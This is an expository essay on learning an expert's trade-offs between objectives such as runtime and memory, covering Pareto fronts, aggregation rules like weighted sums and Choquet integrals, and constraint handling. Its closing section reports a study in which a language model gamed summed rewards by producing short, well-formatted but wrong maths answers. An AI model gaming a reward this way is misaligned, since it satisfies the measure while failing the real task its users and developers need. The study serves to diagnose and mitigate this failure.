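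An edit can be more informative than a comparison between two finished programs because it changes only a small part of the program, which makes it easier to tell what the expert cared about. It may also produce an option the system would never have proposed. The system can still misread an edit, though. The expert may have wrongly expected the cache to save three seconds, or she may have been halfway through a larger change that makes the program worse until it is finished. The parts she leaves alone are weak evidence of approval, since she may not have read them.

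### The double-pendulum example

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the framework with a program that simulates a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. The work goes from a specification to a diagram to code, and the expert can intervene along the way. She might notice in the diagram that one component both calculates the motion and draws it, and ask for two separate components. This change is easy to make before any code exists. The system also learns from the request something about every program it might write later, and it can save the request as a note to consult when it writes the code.

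The example stores her preferences as text, not as a numerical utility. A note such as "keep the physics apart from the drawing" can guide a language model, but it doesn't specify how much speed she would give up for the separation. A search that maximises a score would first have to turn the note into numbers. The example therefore shows how the cooperation might look to the expert, but it doesn't test lifting utilities or reading edits numerically.

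The paper's criticisms of code models, such as their difficulty in keeping track of a complex program, are based on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. Nobody seems to have published a full implementation or a test of the framework, although one may exist. Three of the paper's authors returned to the subject with a new colleague in *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026), which is also theoretical. It sets aside the weaknesses of present systems and argues that even a highly capable AI would need people for some tasks, because the objective of those tasks forms only through interaction.

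### Learning facts or changing values

Dutta and colleagues depart from the usual assumption in assistance games that the expert knows her utility from the start. If her utility is still incomplete, the machine cannot learn a complete one from her behaviour, however accurate its inferences are.

The best reply is that an expert who finds out what is achievable may be learning facts rather than changing what she values. The programmer might ask for the fastest possible program, see that saving the last half second takes 600 megabytes of memory, and settle for a slower one. A fixed utility over runtime and memory explains both her first request and her later choice, because at first she did not know how much memory the extra speed would take.

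Fourati and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that interaction "reveals" a target when it brings out something the person already had but could not express, such as a settled taste in design. It "refines" a target when a broad aim gains specific criteria, as when a researcher who wants a persuasive paper works out that it must be clear, rigorous and accessible. It "constitutes" a target when the standard itself changes. Their example is a designer who first wants a minimalist look and, after exploring alternatives, reorients the project towards accessibility. They concede that hidden but existing preferences plausibly explain some cases of revelation, but argue that this explanation is weaker for refinement and constitution.

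A fixed utility explains several of their illustrations at least as well. In one, a person first regards quality and cost as equally important, then gives quality more weight on seeing that cost hardly varies among the options. Someone with a constant trade-off between the two should do the same. They also cite Herbert Simon's idea that people stop searching when an option meets their standard, and adjust the standard as they learn what is attainable. But a flat-hunter who learns that good flats are common should hold out for longer, even if her taste in flats hasn't changed. The designer's case is harder to explain this way, but she may always have cared whether people could use her designs and only now have learned that the minimalist ones were difficult to use.

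Fourati and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the person's ignorance of the facts. Someone might ask for a picture of a modern coffee shop but, after looking at many pictures, come to want a warm neighbourhood café. A system that foresees this produces a picture of the café at once. They argue that she may turn it down because she has not gone through the comparisons that would have made it appealing. If the system adds an explanation that wins her over, they count the explanation as a compressed form of the same process.

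It is a good argument against skipping the interaction, but it doesn't show that her values changed. She may turn the café down because she hasn't yet seen enough to know she would like it. If any successful explanation counts as helping to form the objective, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the claim.

### An observation that would separate the two accounts

A single change of mind is not enough to show that the programmer's weight has changed. If her weight stayed at 0.5 and her choices had logistic noise with a scale of 0.1, she would contradict herself about 47 per cent of the time when comparing A and B twice.

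Fourati and colleagues suggest looking for path dependence, where people who start with similar aims see different sequences of proposals and end up with different criteria. They add that none of the signs they list, including this one, would be sufficient by itself, because contextual learning and ordinary changes of mind can look the same. Learning is the more serious problem, since people who have seen different proposals also know different things.

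An experiment could deal with that by giving all the experts the same information before the final questions. Researchers would randomly assign experts to see different sequences of programs, then show everyone the same full set, with the same measurements of runtime, memory and anything else they had asked about. Everyone would then compare the same pairs. If the experts had only been discovering facts, the groups should now give similar answers. If their answers still differed, even some weeks later when first impressions had faded, that would be strong evidence that the sequence had shaped what they valued.

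Such an experiment need not be large. Suppose the different sequences led one group to put a weight of 0.50 on time and the other 0.58. Under the same response model, the first group would choose B over A 62 per cent of the time and the second 37 per cent. With one answer from each person, about 60 experts per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the groups gave the same answers, the utility might have existed from the beginning, or both groups might have formed the same one from the same material. In either case, a system could assume a fixed utility with little loss, provided that it showed the expert the full range of options before relying on her answers.

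## The view that the objectives should be kept separate

A system that fixes a weight at the start takes a risk if the expert's weight depends on which programs she has seen. Some researchers would avoid this by not fixing a weight. The system instead keeps runtime and memory as two numbers until the expert chooses a program. It searches for the whole Pareto front, the programs that no other available program dominates, and she picks one from it.

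The search still needs some way to decide what to try next. For example, in the first stage of the method in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (2026), Chen, Dullerud and colleagues draw weights at random. The system tests the candidate that looks most promising under those weights, records the result, draws new weights and repeats. The changing weights send the search to different parts of the front, so that it doesn't return several versions of the same fast program. They are not estimates of what the expert wants.

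### What the expert gains from seeing the front

The programmer can see from the front how much memory each gain in speed requires. Moving from B to C saves two seconds and takes another 400 megabytes, or 200 megabytes per second saved. Moving from C to A saves four more seconds and takes another 300 megabytes, or 75 megabytes per second saved. If she has ruled out C because it uses too much memory for the time it saves, she may still find A worth the extra memory. She could not have known this when she was asked for a weight at the start, because nobody had yet found these programs.

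She can also change her mind without a new search. If her weight on time rises from 0.5 to 0.6, she switches from B to A, which is already on the list. A system that had searched only for the best program at 0.5 might never have found A.

This works as long as her criteria stay the same. If she decides halfway through that readability matters too, someone has to score every program on it, including the ones the system has already discarded. C dominates D on runtime and memory, but if D is the most readable of the four, it belongs on the new front. If new criteria are likely, the system should therefore keep the programs it rejects.

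### Alternatives the expert cannot rank

The expert may be unable to say whether A or B is better, because one is much faster and the other uses much less memory. Under a response model, this would be a sign that the two have nearly equal utility. Philosophers have a test for whether that is right. Suppose program A′ is like A but uses 200 megabytes less memory. She clearly prefers A′ to A. If A and B were equally good, she should also prefer A′ to B, but she may still be unable to choose.

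In that case no utility function fits her preferences. By the theorem that Benavoli and Azzimonti restate, one can fit only if someone who prefers A′ to A also prefers A′ to B, or B to A, and she has neither preference. A scalar utility must rank A above, below or level with B, and she believes none of these is right.

The worry is old. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern questioned the axiom that a person can rank any two options, although their own theory of utility relies on it. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann argued that it is a mistake to force a choice on someone who has no preference.

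A defender of the fixed utility can reply that an expert with a definite utility might easily compare A′ with A, because they differ in only one respect, and still struggle to compare A′ with B. Repeated questions could help settle this. Suppose she picks A over B half the time, her weight on time is 0.5 and her answers have logistic noise with a scale of 0.1. The saving of 200 megabytes should then make her pick A′ over B about 73 per cent of the time, and around 65 answers to each question would probably reveal the difference. If the improvement made no difference to her choices, that would be evidence that she cannot rank the two.

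### The loss from training on one weighting

Gans makes a related argument about language models. A developer can train a model on one weighting of several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer can instead leave the model as it is, generate many outputs, and select among them once the user's weighting is clear.

Suppose that the original model produces output $z$ with probability $\pi_0(z)$, from a finite list, and that $r_w(z)$ is the weighted sum of the output's scores under weights $w$. Standard training on $w$, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, gives

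$$\pi_w(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{\,r_w(z)/\lambda},$$

where a small $\lambda$ means a weak penalty and therefore hard training. The theorem assumes that the user's weights may turn out to be different from $w$, and that the two weightings have different outputs as their single best. If $\lambda$ is small enough, selecting afterwards then gives a higher expected utility than training on $w$. For a user with weights $w'$, the loss from training on $w$ is

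$$\max_z r_{w'}(z) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_w}\big[r_{w'}(z)\big].$$

Suppose a generator produces each of the four programs equally often. The developer trains it with a weight of 0.5 on time, but the user's weight turns out to be 0.7. The best program for her is A, worth 0.69, and the untrained generator gives her 0.495 on average. Mild training, with $\lambda = 0.1$, raises this average to about 0.545 because it makes D rare, and D is a poor program under either weight. Very hard training makes the generator produce almost only B, which is worth 0.48 to her. That is 0.21 less than A and slightly less than the untrained generator's average.

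The theorem assumes an ideal selector that can choose from every output the model could produce, using the user's exact weights and no time or computation, so no trained model could beat it. A real system has to draw samples. If a program as good as A turns up once in 1,000 outputs, the system needs about 3,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of getting one. Gans accepts that training on a weighting can be the better choice when sampling takes this much work. He also proves that training can help only if the weighting is stable and the scores are accurate. His argument is therefore strongest where users differ or change their minds and good outputs are easy to generate.

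### Learning several objectives from comparisons

Runtime and memory are easy to keep separate because a system can measure them directly. Keeping objectives separate is harder when the system has to learn them from the expert's comparisons. Drago and colleagues study this problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act by trial and error. In the preference-based version, an expert compares whole sequences of actions, such as two drives by a self-driving car. She usually has to say which is better, but Drago and colleagues also let her answer that the two are equally good or incomparable.

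They assume that she has a known number $d$ of separate utilities, for speed and safety, say. If $\delta_i$ is the first option's advantage on objective $i$ and $\bar\delta$ is the average advantage, each answer gets a score:

$$\text{first better: } \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i \qquad \text{second better: } -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$$

$$\text{equally good: } \alpha \qquad \text{incomparable: } \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta$$

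The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The square root is large when the objectives disagree, and $\gamma$ sets how readily disagreement makes her answer "incomparable". With the four programs' local utilities in units of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, she calls A and B incomparable 95 per cent of the time. Between C and D, she prefers C 68 per cent of the time and answers "incomparable" only 16 per cent.

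Such a model is harder to fit than the logistic model of a single utility. With a single utility that is linear in the options' features, the fitting error is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search that always moves downhill reaches the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can both have a convex error and meet their basic requirements for how an expert should answer. An expert is likely to answer "incomparable" when the first option is much faster and the second much safer, and just as likely to when the options are swapped, but unlikely to when they are equally fast and equally safe. The error for that answer is therefore low on both sides and high in between, so a downhill search can get stuck on the wrong side.

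This problem may be mild in practice. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a thesis on closely related models, Bianconi used 44,850 labelled pairs of routes through a small grid with three objectives. He fitted each of two models ten times, and each model's final errors differed by less than 1 per cent across the fits. However, the expert was simulated, and similar errors don't show that the fits recovered the right objectives.

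Drago and colleagues prove that, under their model, when there are three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the expert's answers equally well, even after unlimited comparisons. With two objectives, the system can recover both, but it cannot tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. It can always recover the sum of the objectives, so it can always find the option with the highest total.

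These limits affect how much of the front the system can find. With two objectives, if the system does not set $\gamma$ too low, every option that is best under some weighting of the learned objectives lies on the true front, though the system may miss other parts of the front. With three objectives, this holds exactly only for nearly equal weights and approximately for other weights. With more than three, it is guaranteed only for nearly equal weights.

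The expert's comparisons identify a single total better than the objectives behind it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the learned objectives separate. A system can avoid this by asking about one objective at a time, for instance which of two programs is more readable. Drago and colleagues note that some earlier methods do this, but it requires more questions and an expert who can judge readability apart from everything else.

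### How large the front becomes

The main cost of the approach is the size of the front. With two criteria, it is easy to work out. Put 1,000 programs in order of speed, fastest first. The tenth is on the front only if it uses less memory than the nine before it, and if memory use is unrelated to speed, the chance of that is one in ten. The expected number of programs on the front is therefore

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{1000} \approx 7.5.$$

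The same reasoning works for each further criterion. If $M_k(n)$ is the expected size of the front for $n$ programs and $k$ independent criteria, then

$$M_{k+1}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_k(i)}{i}, \qquad M_1(i) = 1.$$

*Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) gives an equivalent form of this link between $k$ and $k+1$ criteria. For 1,000 programs, the link implies the following sizes.

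| Independent criteria | Programs on the front, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

With ten criteria, most programs are best on some criterion or combination of criteria, so removing the dominated ones hardly helps. The size of the Pareto front depends much less on the number of programs than on the number of criteria. *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010) cites a known lower bound in which the front for $2^n$ independent points and $d+1$ criteria grows at least as fast as $n^d$. The front thus grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of points. With three criteria, going from a thousand programs to a million enlarges the front only from 29 to about 104.

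Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because programs often run faster by storing more. Suppose the two local utilities can never add up to more than 1, and the programs are spread evenly over the allowed combinations. About 55 of the 1,000 programs are then on the front instead of 7. With a third criterion that is independent of the other two, a formula in *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) gives about 105 instead of 29.

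The system also has to test many programs that turn out not to be on the front. If one test takes an hour, testing all 1,000 takes six weeks of machine time. The expert then has to read the results, which at ten minutes per program takes her about five hours for 29 programs and nearly thirteen for 76.

### Showing only part of the front

Defenders of the approach can reply that hardly anyone needs the whole front. Chen and colleagues make this point about brachytherapy, a cancer treatment that places a radiation source inside the body, close to the tumour. Clinicians want a high dose to the tumour and low doses to the organs around it. They think in terms of limits a plan must stay within and targets it should reach. The method takes a limit and a target for every objective, gives any plan that breaks a limit a utility of minus infinity, and searches mainly among plans that meet the targets.

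From what it finds, the system draws up a shortlist. If $X$ is the set of available solutions and $U_w(x)$ is the utility of $x$ to an expert with weights $w$, the ideal shortlist $S$ of at most $k$ solutions achieves

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\; \min_{w}\; \frac{\max_{x\in S} U_w(x)}{\max_{x\in X} U_w(x)}.$$

This is the largest share of the best possible utility that the shortlist can guarantee her, whatever her weights. If her utility is a weighted sum, the best shortlist of one from programs A, B and C is C, which guarantees 56 per cent, against 33 for B and 22 for A. The best shortlist of two is A and B, which guarantees 100 per cent because C never has the highest weighted sum.

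Across the applications that Chen and colleagues tested, a shortlist of five solutions kept over 99 per cent of the utility of the much larger set it came from. In a real cervical cancer case with four objectives, the shortlist included a plan that dominated the one from the clinical record. But Chen and colleagues simulated the clinicians' preferences, drawing them from around the targets that the method already had. This result therefore shows that a short list can replace a long one if the limits and targets are right. An expert who sets a limit too tightly will not see the solutions it rules out, even if she would have preferred one of them.

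An expert who cannot state limits on the objectives can compare options instead, and the system can learn from those comparisons which part of the Pareto front to explore. This saves tests and reading time, but the system is then using a learned utility again, if only to choose where to search.

### Who combines the objectives, and when

Someone eventually has to choose one program, and that choice is a comparison. If the programmer picks A from a front of A, B and C, a system that assumes a weighted sum can infer that her weight on time is at least 0.54. That inference is wrong if she picked A without thinking it better than B, but she still made a single decision from two numbers.

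She may also do it badly. Gans describes a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. He finds that it is better to build the preferences into a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes when the effort this saves the user is worth more than the information it loses. He adds that a simpler display can sometimes save the same effort without losing anything in training. A shortlist of five plans is one such display.

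This view therefore differs from the other two on when to combine the objectives and who should combine them. The expert can do so by eye once the programs exist, or the system can use a formula while it is still choosing which programs to test.

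## Which rule for combining objectives can represent the expert's trade-offs

Combining runtime and memory by formula requires choosing an aggregation function as well as its weights. The table shows the four programs' scores under four such functions: a weighted sum with 0.6 on time, the product of the two local utilities, their minimum, and a Choquet integral, which can account for interactions between criteria.

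| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.28 | A |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.04 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | C |
| Choquet integral | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.19 | C |

D comes last under all of these rules, so dominance gives no reason to reject any of them. Only the expert's preferences can rule one out, because each rule fits only an expert whose preferences meet certain conditions.

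### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum,

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_K) = \sum_k w_k u_k,$$

gives every megabyte saved the same value, however many the program has already saved and however it does on the other criteria. Curves in place of straight lines, as in robust ordinal regression, drop the assumption that every megabyte counts equally. What remains is the assumption that the criteria contribute separately, which rests on a condition that decision analysts call preferential independence.

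Suppose readability is a third criterion. Preferential independence then requires the programmer's ranking of two equally readable programs to be the same however readable they are. Her preferences would violate this if she chose the faster of two readable programs, because she will put it into service, but the leaner of two unreadable ones, because she will run it once on a small laptop. With three or more criteria, preferential independence for every group of criteria is enough, under mild technical conditions, for some sum of curves to represent her preferences. With only two criteria, it requires little more than that faster and leaner are always better, and a sum needs a further condition.

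No weighted sum can represent an expert who prefers C to both A and B. Averaging the local utilities of A and B, with B counted twice, gives 0.50 on runtime and 0.67 on memory. A weighted sum gives this mixture the same average of A's and B's scores, so A or B must score at least as high as the mixture. The mixture matches C on runtime and beats it on memory, so C loses to A or B if memory has any weight. If memory has none, A wins outright. C could win under some choice of weights only if it used less than 333 megabytes. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same situation with a point on the Pareto front that no choice of weights can select. This happens wherever the front bends inwards between two better-placed neighbours.

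Her choice of C does not show which assumption failed. She may care less about seconds and megabytes once a program is good enough, in which case a sum of curves still fits. Or the criteria may interact, and then no sum does. Three more comparisons can sometimes tell these cases apart. Suppose she prefers a program that takes 1 second and 900 megabytes to one that takes 8 seconds and 500 megabytes. She also prefers 8 seconds and 700 megabytes to 5 seconds and 900 megabytes. For a sum of curves, this means

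$$v_1(1\text{ s}) + v_2(900) > v_1(8\text{ s}) + v_2(500),$$
$$v_1(8\text{ s}) + v_2(700) > v_1(5\text{ s}) + v_2(900).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the terms for 8 seconds and 900 megabytes, and leaves

$$v_1(1\text{ s}) + v_2(700) > v_1(5\text{ s}) + v_2(500).$$

She must therefore prefer 1 second and 700 megabytes to C, whatever the curves look like. If she prefers C and has not made a mistake, the criteria interact. An expert with the Choquet utility in the table would give this pattern of answers.

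### Products, minimums and strict priorities

The weighted product is

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_K) = \prod_k u_k^{w_k}.$$

The logarithm of the weighted product, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function, is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the local utilities, and so a sum of curves whose shape is fixed in advance. The product suits an expert who values equal proportional gains equally, so that raising a local utility from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.9. With equal exponents, a small gain raises the score more when it is made on a program's weaker objective. For A, a small gain in memory utility raises the score 4.5 times as much as the same gain in runtime utility.

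A product can select C where a weighted sum cannot. The plain product in the table picks B, but with exponents of 0.6 on time and 0.4 on memory, C scores 0.50 against 0.49 for A and 0.47 for B. C wins for any exponent on time between about 0.54 and 0.61. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that on a front that bends inwards, the geometric mean picks points near the centre while the arithmetic mean picks the extremes. The claim about the geometric mean describes only a tendency, since the plain product here still picks B.

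The Chebyshev rule judges a program by its weakest criterion, relative to how much the expert demands of each:

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_K) = \min_k \frac{u_k}{w_k}.$$

With equal weights, this rule ranks programs by their plain minimum. It assumes that no surplus on one criterion makes up for a shortfall on another, but it can select any Pareto-optimal program with positive scores. If the weights are proportional to that program's own local utilities, all its ratios are equal, and a rival could score higher only by beating it on every criterion, which Pareto optimality rules out. For example, C wins for any weight on time between 0.375 and about 0.71.

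Under this rule, improving any criterion but the weakest also leaves the score unchanged. With equal weights, a program that takes 5 seconds and uses 100 megabytes scores no higher than C, which takes as long and uses five times the memory. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the sum, which breaks such ties.

Ozaki and colleagues used the Chebyshev rule as the learned utility in a search for preferred solutions. They inferred its weights from pairwise comparisons and from improvement requests, in which the expert names the criterion she would most like to see improved. Under this rule, she names the criterion with the smallest ratio unless she makes an error. If the programmer looks at C and asks for more speed, her weight on time is above 0.5, so one request gives as much information as a well-chosen comparison. For experts whom the Chebyshev rule does not fit, they proposed a Gaussian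 process that favours functions in which more of each criterion is better.

Some experts rank options lexicographically, using one criterion first and the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. The programmer takes A if runtime comes first and B if memory does, and she never takes C. Putting runtime first means that no saving in memory is worth any loss of speed. A weighted sum can reproduce this ranking if measurements are coarse. For example, if different runtimes are always at least a tenth of a second apart, a weight just over 0.99 on time is enough. If runtimes can differ by arbitrarily little, no weight is high enough, and no real-valued utility can represent the order.

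Strict priorities in practice usually come with a tolerance, which makes them even harder to represent. Suppose the programmer treats runtimes within a second of each other as equal and then prefers the program that uses less memory. Among programs that take 5.0, 5.8 and 6.6 seconds and use 500, 400 and 300 megabytes, she prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third. No aggregation function can represent these preferences, because they form a cycle.

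### The Choquet integral

Angilella, Corrente and Greco (2018), in *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model*, write that it is very often unrealistic to assume that criteria do not interact. Their example is someone choosing a sports car. Top speed and acceleration are partly redundant, because fast cars generally accelerate well, so together they matter less than the sum of their separate importance. Top speed and a low price reinforce each other, because a car that is both fast and cheap is rare.

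The Choquet integral represents such effects by giving a weight to every set of criteria, and not only to each criterion. The function $\mu$ that supplies these weights is a capacity. It is 0 for the empty set and 1 for all criteria together, and it never falls when a set gains a member. With the local utilities sorted from smallest to largest, $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(K)}$, and $u_{(0)} = 0$,

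$$F(u_1,\dots,u_K) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(u_{(i)} - u_{(i-1)}\big)\,\mu(N_i),$$

where $N_i$ is the set of criteria from the $i$-th place upwards. Take program B and a capacity of 0.3 on runtime alone and 0.3 on memory alone. Both criteria reach 0.3, and that part counts in full. Only memory goes on from 0.3 to 0.9, so the remaining 0.6 counts at 0.3, and B scores 0.48. The same calculation gives A 0.41 and C 0.50, which fits an expert who prefers C to B and B to A.

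With two criteria and this capacity, the formula simplifies to

$$F = 0.3\,u_1 + 0.3\,u_2 + 0.4\min(u_1,u_2).$$

The rule therefore blends a weighted sum with a minimum. It would reduce to a weighted sum if the two single capacities added up to 1, and to the minimum if both were 0. For C to come first, the capacity has to be below 0.43 for runtime and below a third for memory. These add up to less than 0.77, so the criteria must reinforce each other.

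Angilella and colleagues sample many capacities that agree with the expert's answers and report how often each option takes each rank. Suppose the programmer has said only that she prefers B to A, and the system draws the two single capacities uniformly between 0 and 1. C comes first in one sixth of the capacities that agree with her, and B comes first in the rest. A system that considered only weighted sums would never rank C first. If she adds that she prefers C to B, C comes first in every remaining capacity.

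### A network that learns the rule

An expert's trade-offs may fit none of these formulas. A more flexible approach assumes only that a higher local utility never makes a program worse. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) trains neural networks that take the criteria as inputs and output the scalar utility. All their connection weights are positive, so a rise in any input should raise the output. Guaranteeing this also requires an activation function that never decreases, but the Swish function used in the paper decreases slightly for inputs below about −1.3. Training penalises a network when it does not score the expert's chosen option far enough above the other. Eight networks start from different random weights, and the spread of their outputs measures the system's uncertainty.

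They tested the method on six problems, running each 20 times. They simulated experts with noisy judgements, whose hidden utilities ranged from a weighted sum to a Cobb–Douglas function. Each run started with 10 or 20 comparisons and added one per round. Apart from a benchmark that was given the true utility, the networks generally came closest to the best achievable utility, ahead of the Gaussian-process model of Lin and colleagues. A linear model did slightly better than the networks when the hidden utility was a weighted sum, and worse on the other problems. The networks did worse without the positive weights, but still beat the Gaussian process.

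The tests favoured the method because they used only hidden utilities that rise with every criterion, as the method assumes. That assumption would be wrong for the material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, unless someone first replaced the stiffness criterion with closeness to the target stiffness.

### The scale as part of the rule

Stretching the memory scale from 1000 to 2000 megabytes reverses the ranking of A and B under equal weights, and it also changes the ranking under more complicated rules. On the longer scale, the memory utilities of A, B and C become 0.60, 0.95 and 0.75. A then wins under every rule in the first table, including the minimum and the Choquet integral, so the choice among these rules no longer affects the winner.

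Adding a constant to one local utility doesn't change how a weighted sum orders the options, and multiplying one by a constant doesn't change how a product orders them. A minimum or a Choquet integral keeps its order only if every criterion undergoes the same change, because both rules compare the criteria directly. Angilella and colleagues point out that this requires a car buyer to be able to say whether a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour is as valuable as a price of 35,000 euros.

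So we cannot settle the local utilities first and choose the aggregation function afterwards. Labreuche and Grabisch (2018) make this point in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* and propose a procedure that builds both from the same kind of judgement. On every criterion, the expert fixes a completely unacceptable level and a perfectly satisfactory level, each of which means the same across criteria. To scale runtime, she judges programs that differ in runtime and are unacceptable on everything else. To find the capacity, she judges programs that are perfect on some criteria and unacceptable on the others. A capacity of 0.3 on runtime then means that an instantaneous program with unacceptable memory use is 0.3 times as satisfying to her as a perfect one.

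Labreuche and Grabisch prove that, given this information and some natural conditions on measurement, the Choquet integral is the only possible rule. Their result makes the strong assumption that the expert can say how many times larger one difference in satisfaction is than another. Many experts cannot, which is why pairwise comparisons were attractive. Angilella and colleagues ask less of her by searching for common scales that agree with her comparisons and showing how the ranking varies among them.

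### Hard constraints

In a weighted sum, good scores on other criteria can make up for violating a hard constraint, such as correct output. Suppose correctness counts as 1 or 0 and has the same weight as runtime and memory. A program that does nothing, and so uses no time or memory, scores two thirds, the same as C, which is correct. A weight above one half on correctness would put every correct program ahead of every incorrect one, but it is more direct to multiply the whole score by the 1 or 0, or to discard incorrect programs.

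A filter works when the system is choosing among finished candidates. It is less useful for a system that is still learning to produce them, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt both score zero. Gao and colleagues deal with this in a language model that modifies molecules for drug design. The model has to improve the properties in which a molecule falls short, without spoiling those that are already good. In training, each requirement becomes a steep but smooth curve,

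$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (v - T)}},$$

where $v$ is the value of the property and $T$ the target. If $\alpha$ is 5 divided by the required improvement, a molecule with no improvement scores 0.007, one halfway to the target 0.08 and one at the target 0.5. Two such curves multiplied together keep a good property inside a tolerated band. When the trained model proposes 20 candidates for a molecule, a hard filter removes those that miss a requirement, and the system picks the one with the largest improvement from the rest. If none passes, it takes the largest improvement anyway.

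The rule for combining these scores determines how much the reward drops when one property is neglected. If two of three properties score 0.99 and the third has not improved, the arithmetic mean is 0.66, so neglecting the third property lowers the reward by only a third. The geometric mean of the same scores is 0.19, a much larger drop.

Gao and colleagues compared the rules on five tasks with 500 test molecules each. A modified molecule counted as a success if every deficient property improved by a set margin and every good one stayed within its margin. The success rate was 33.7 per cent before this training, 24.2 per cent after training on the arithmetic mean, and 39.7 per cent after training on the geometric mean. When they used the geometric mean and also put every property through the steep curve, the rate rose to 48.9 per cent. Rescaling the properties this way added 9.2 percentage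 points, more than the 6 points gained from training on the geometric mean alone.

They repeated the comparison with a training algorithm that first standardises each property separately. Standardised scores can be negative, which rules out a geometric mean, so they used a smooth version of the minimum,

$$F = -\frac{1}{k}\log \sum_i e^{-k u_i}.$$

With a large $k$, the smooth minimum is close to the true minimum. At $k = 10$, more than 99 per cent of the incentive to improve B is to improve its runtime. With a small $k$, the rule behaves like an average. On the four programs, it prefers C to B only when $k$ is above about 2.4. Gao and colleagues used $k = 1$ on the standardised scores. Success was 9.5 per cent with the arithmetic mean, 37.3 per cent with the smooth minimum, and 47.0 per cent when the steep curves were added to the smooth minimum.

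These differences are large, but the measure of success requires every property to pass, which is close to what a minimum rewards. The results are good evidence that the rule should match the requirement, but they don't show that people judge medicines or programs by their weakest property. A computer model predicted most of the properties, and nobody tested the molecules in a laboratory.

### Combining before or after averaging

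Solutions often have random outcomes. A program's runtime varies with its input, and a code generator returns different programs on different attempts. A system can combine the criteria into one score for each outcome and then average the scores, or average each criterion over the outcomes and then combine the averages. The order makes no difference to a weighted sum, but it can change which solution scores highest under any other rule in the first table.

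Suppose one generator returns A or B with equal chance and another always returns C. Over many attempts, the first generator's local utilities average 0.60 and 0.55. The minimum of these averages is 0.55, higher than C's 0.50. But each program the first generator returns has a minimum of either 0.20 or 0.30, and these minimums average 0.25, half of C's score. The ranking of the two generators also reverses under the product and the Choquet integral.

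The right order depends on what the expert experiences. If she receives one program and has to use it, the system should combine the criteria for each program before averaging. If she runs thousands of jobs and pays for total machine time and total memory, she cares about the averages, and a mixture of some fast programs and some low-memory ones may serve her better than a moderate program every time.

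*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of averaging and combining also changes how a system should act. It scores two objectives by the sum of their logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the objectives. In its small example, an even mixture of two lopsided actions scores log 25 if the system averages first and log 9 if it combines first, while a balanced action scores log 16 either way. Averaging first therefore makes a random mixture best, although neither of its actions would be best alone. Combining first makes the best next step depend on what has already happened, because someone who has already gained plenty on one objective has more to gain on the other. *AETDICE* also allows both orders at once. A system could score each outcome in several ways, average each score, and then combine the averages by a rule that favours balance. This would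 suit a team of programmers who each judge single programs differently but want nobody to do badly on average.

### When the combined score rises and the results get worse

A rule can rank finished solutions sensibly and still be a poor guide when searching for them. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with three rewards: for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. They added the rewards with equal weights. Over five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the part of it that rewarded correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong. Its average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9 per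 cent before training to 37.5 per cent.

This can happen even when none of the three rewards is faulty, unlike the exploitation of errors in a learned reward model. The sum also ranks answers reasonably, giving 3 to a correct, tidy and short answer and 2 to a wrong one with the same form. The difficulty is getting from 2 to 3. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If each attempt has a 26 per cent chance of being correct, about nine groups in ten contain a correct answer. At 9 per cent, only about half do, and fewer if the correct answers cluster on the easy problems. Format and length are easy to learn early, and as the answers become short to satisfy them, training has fewer and fewer correct ones to reinforce.

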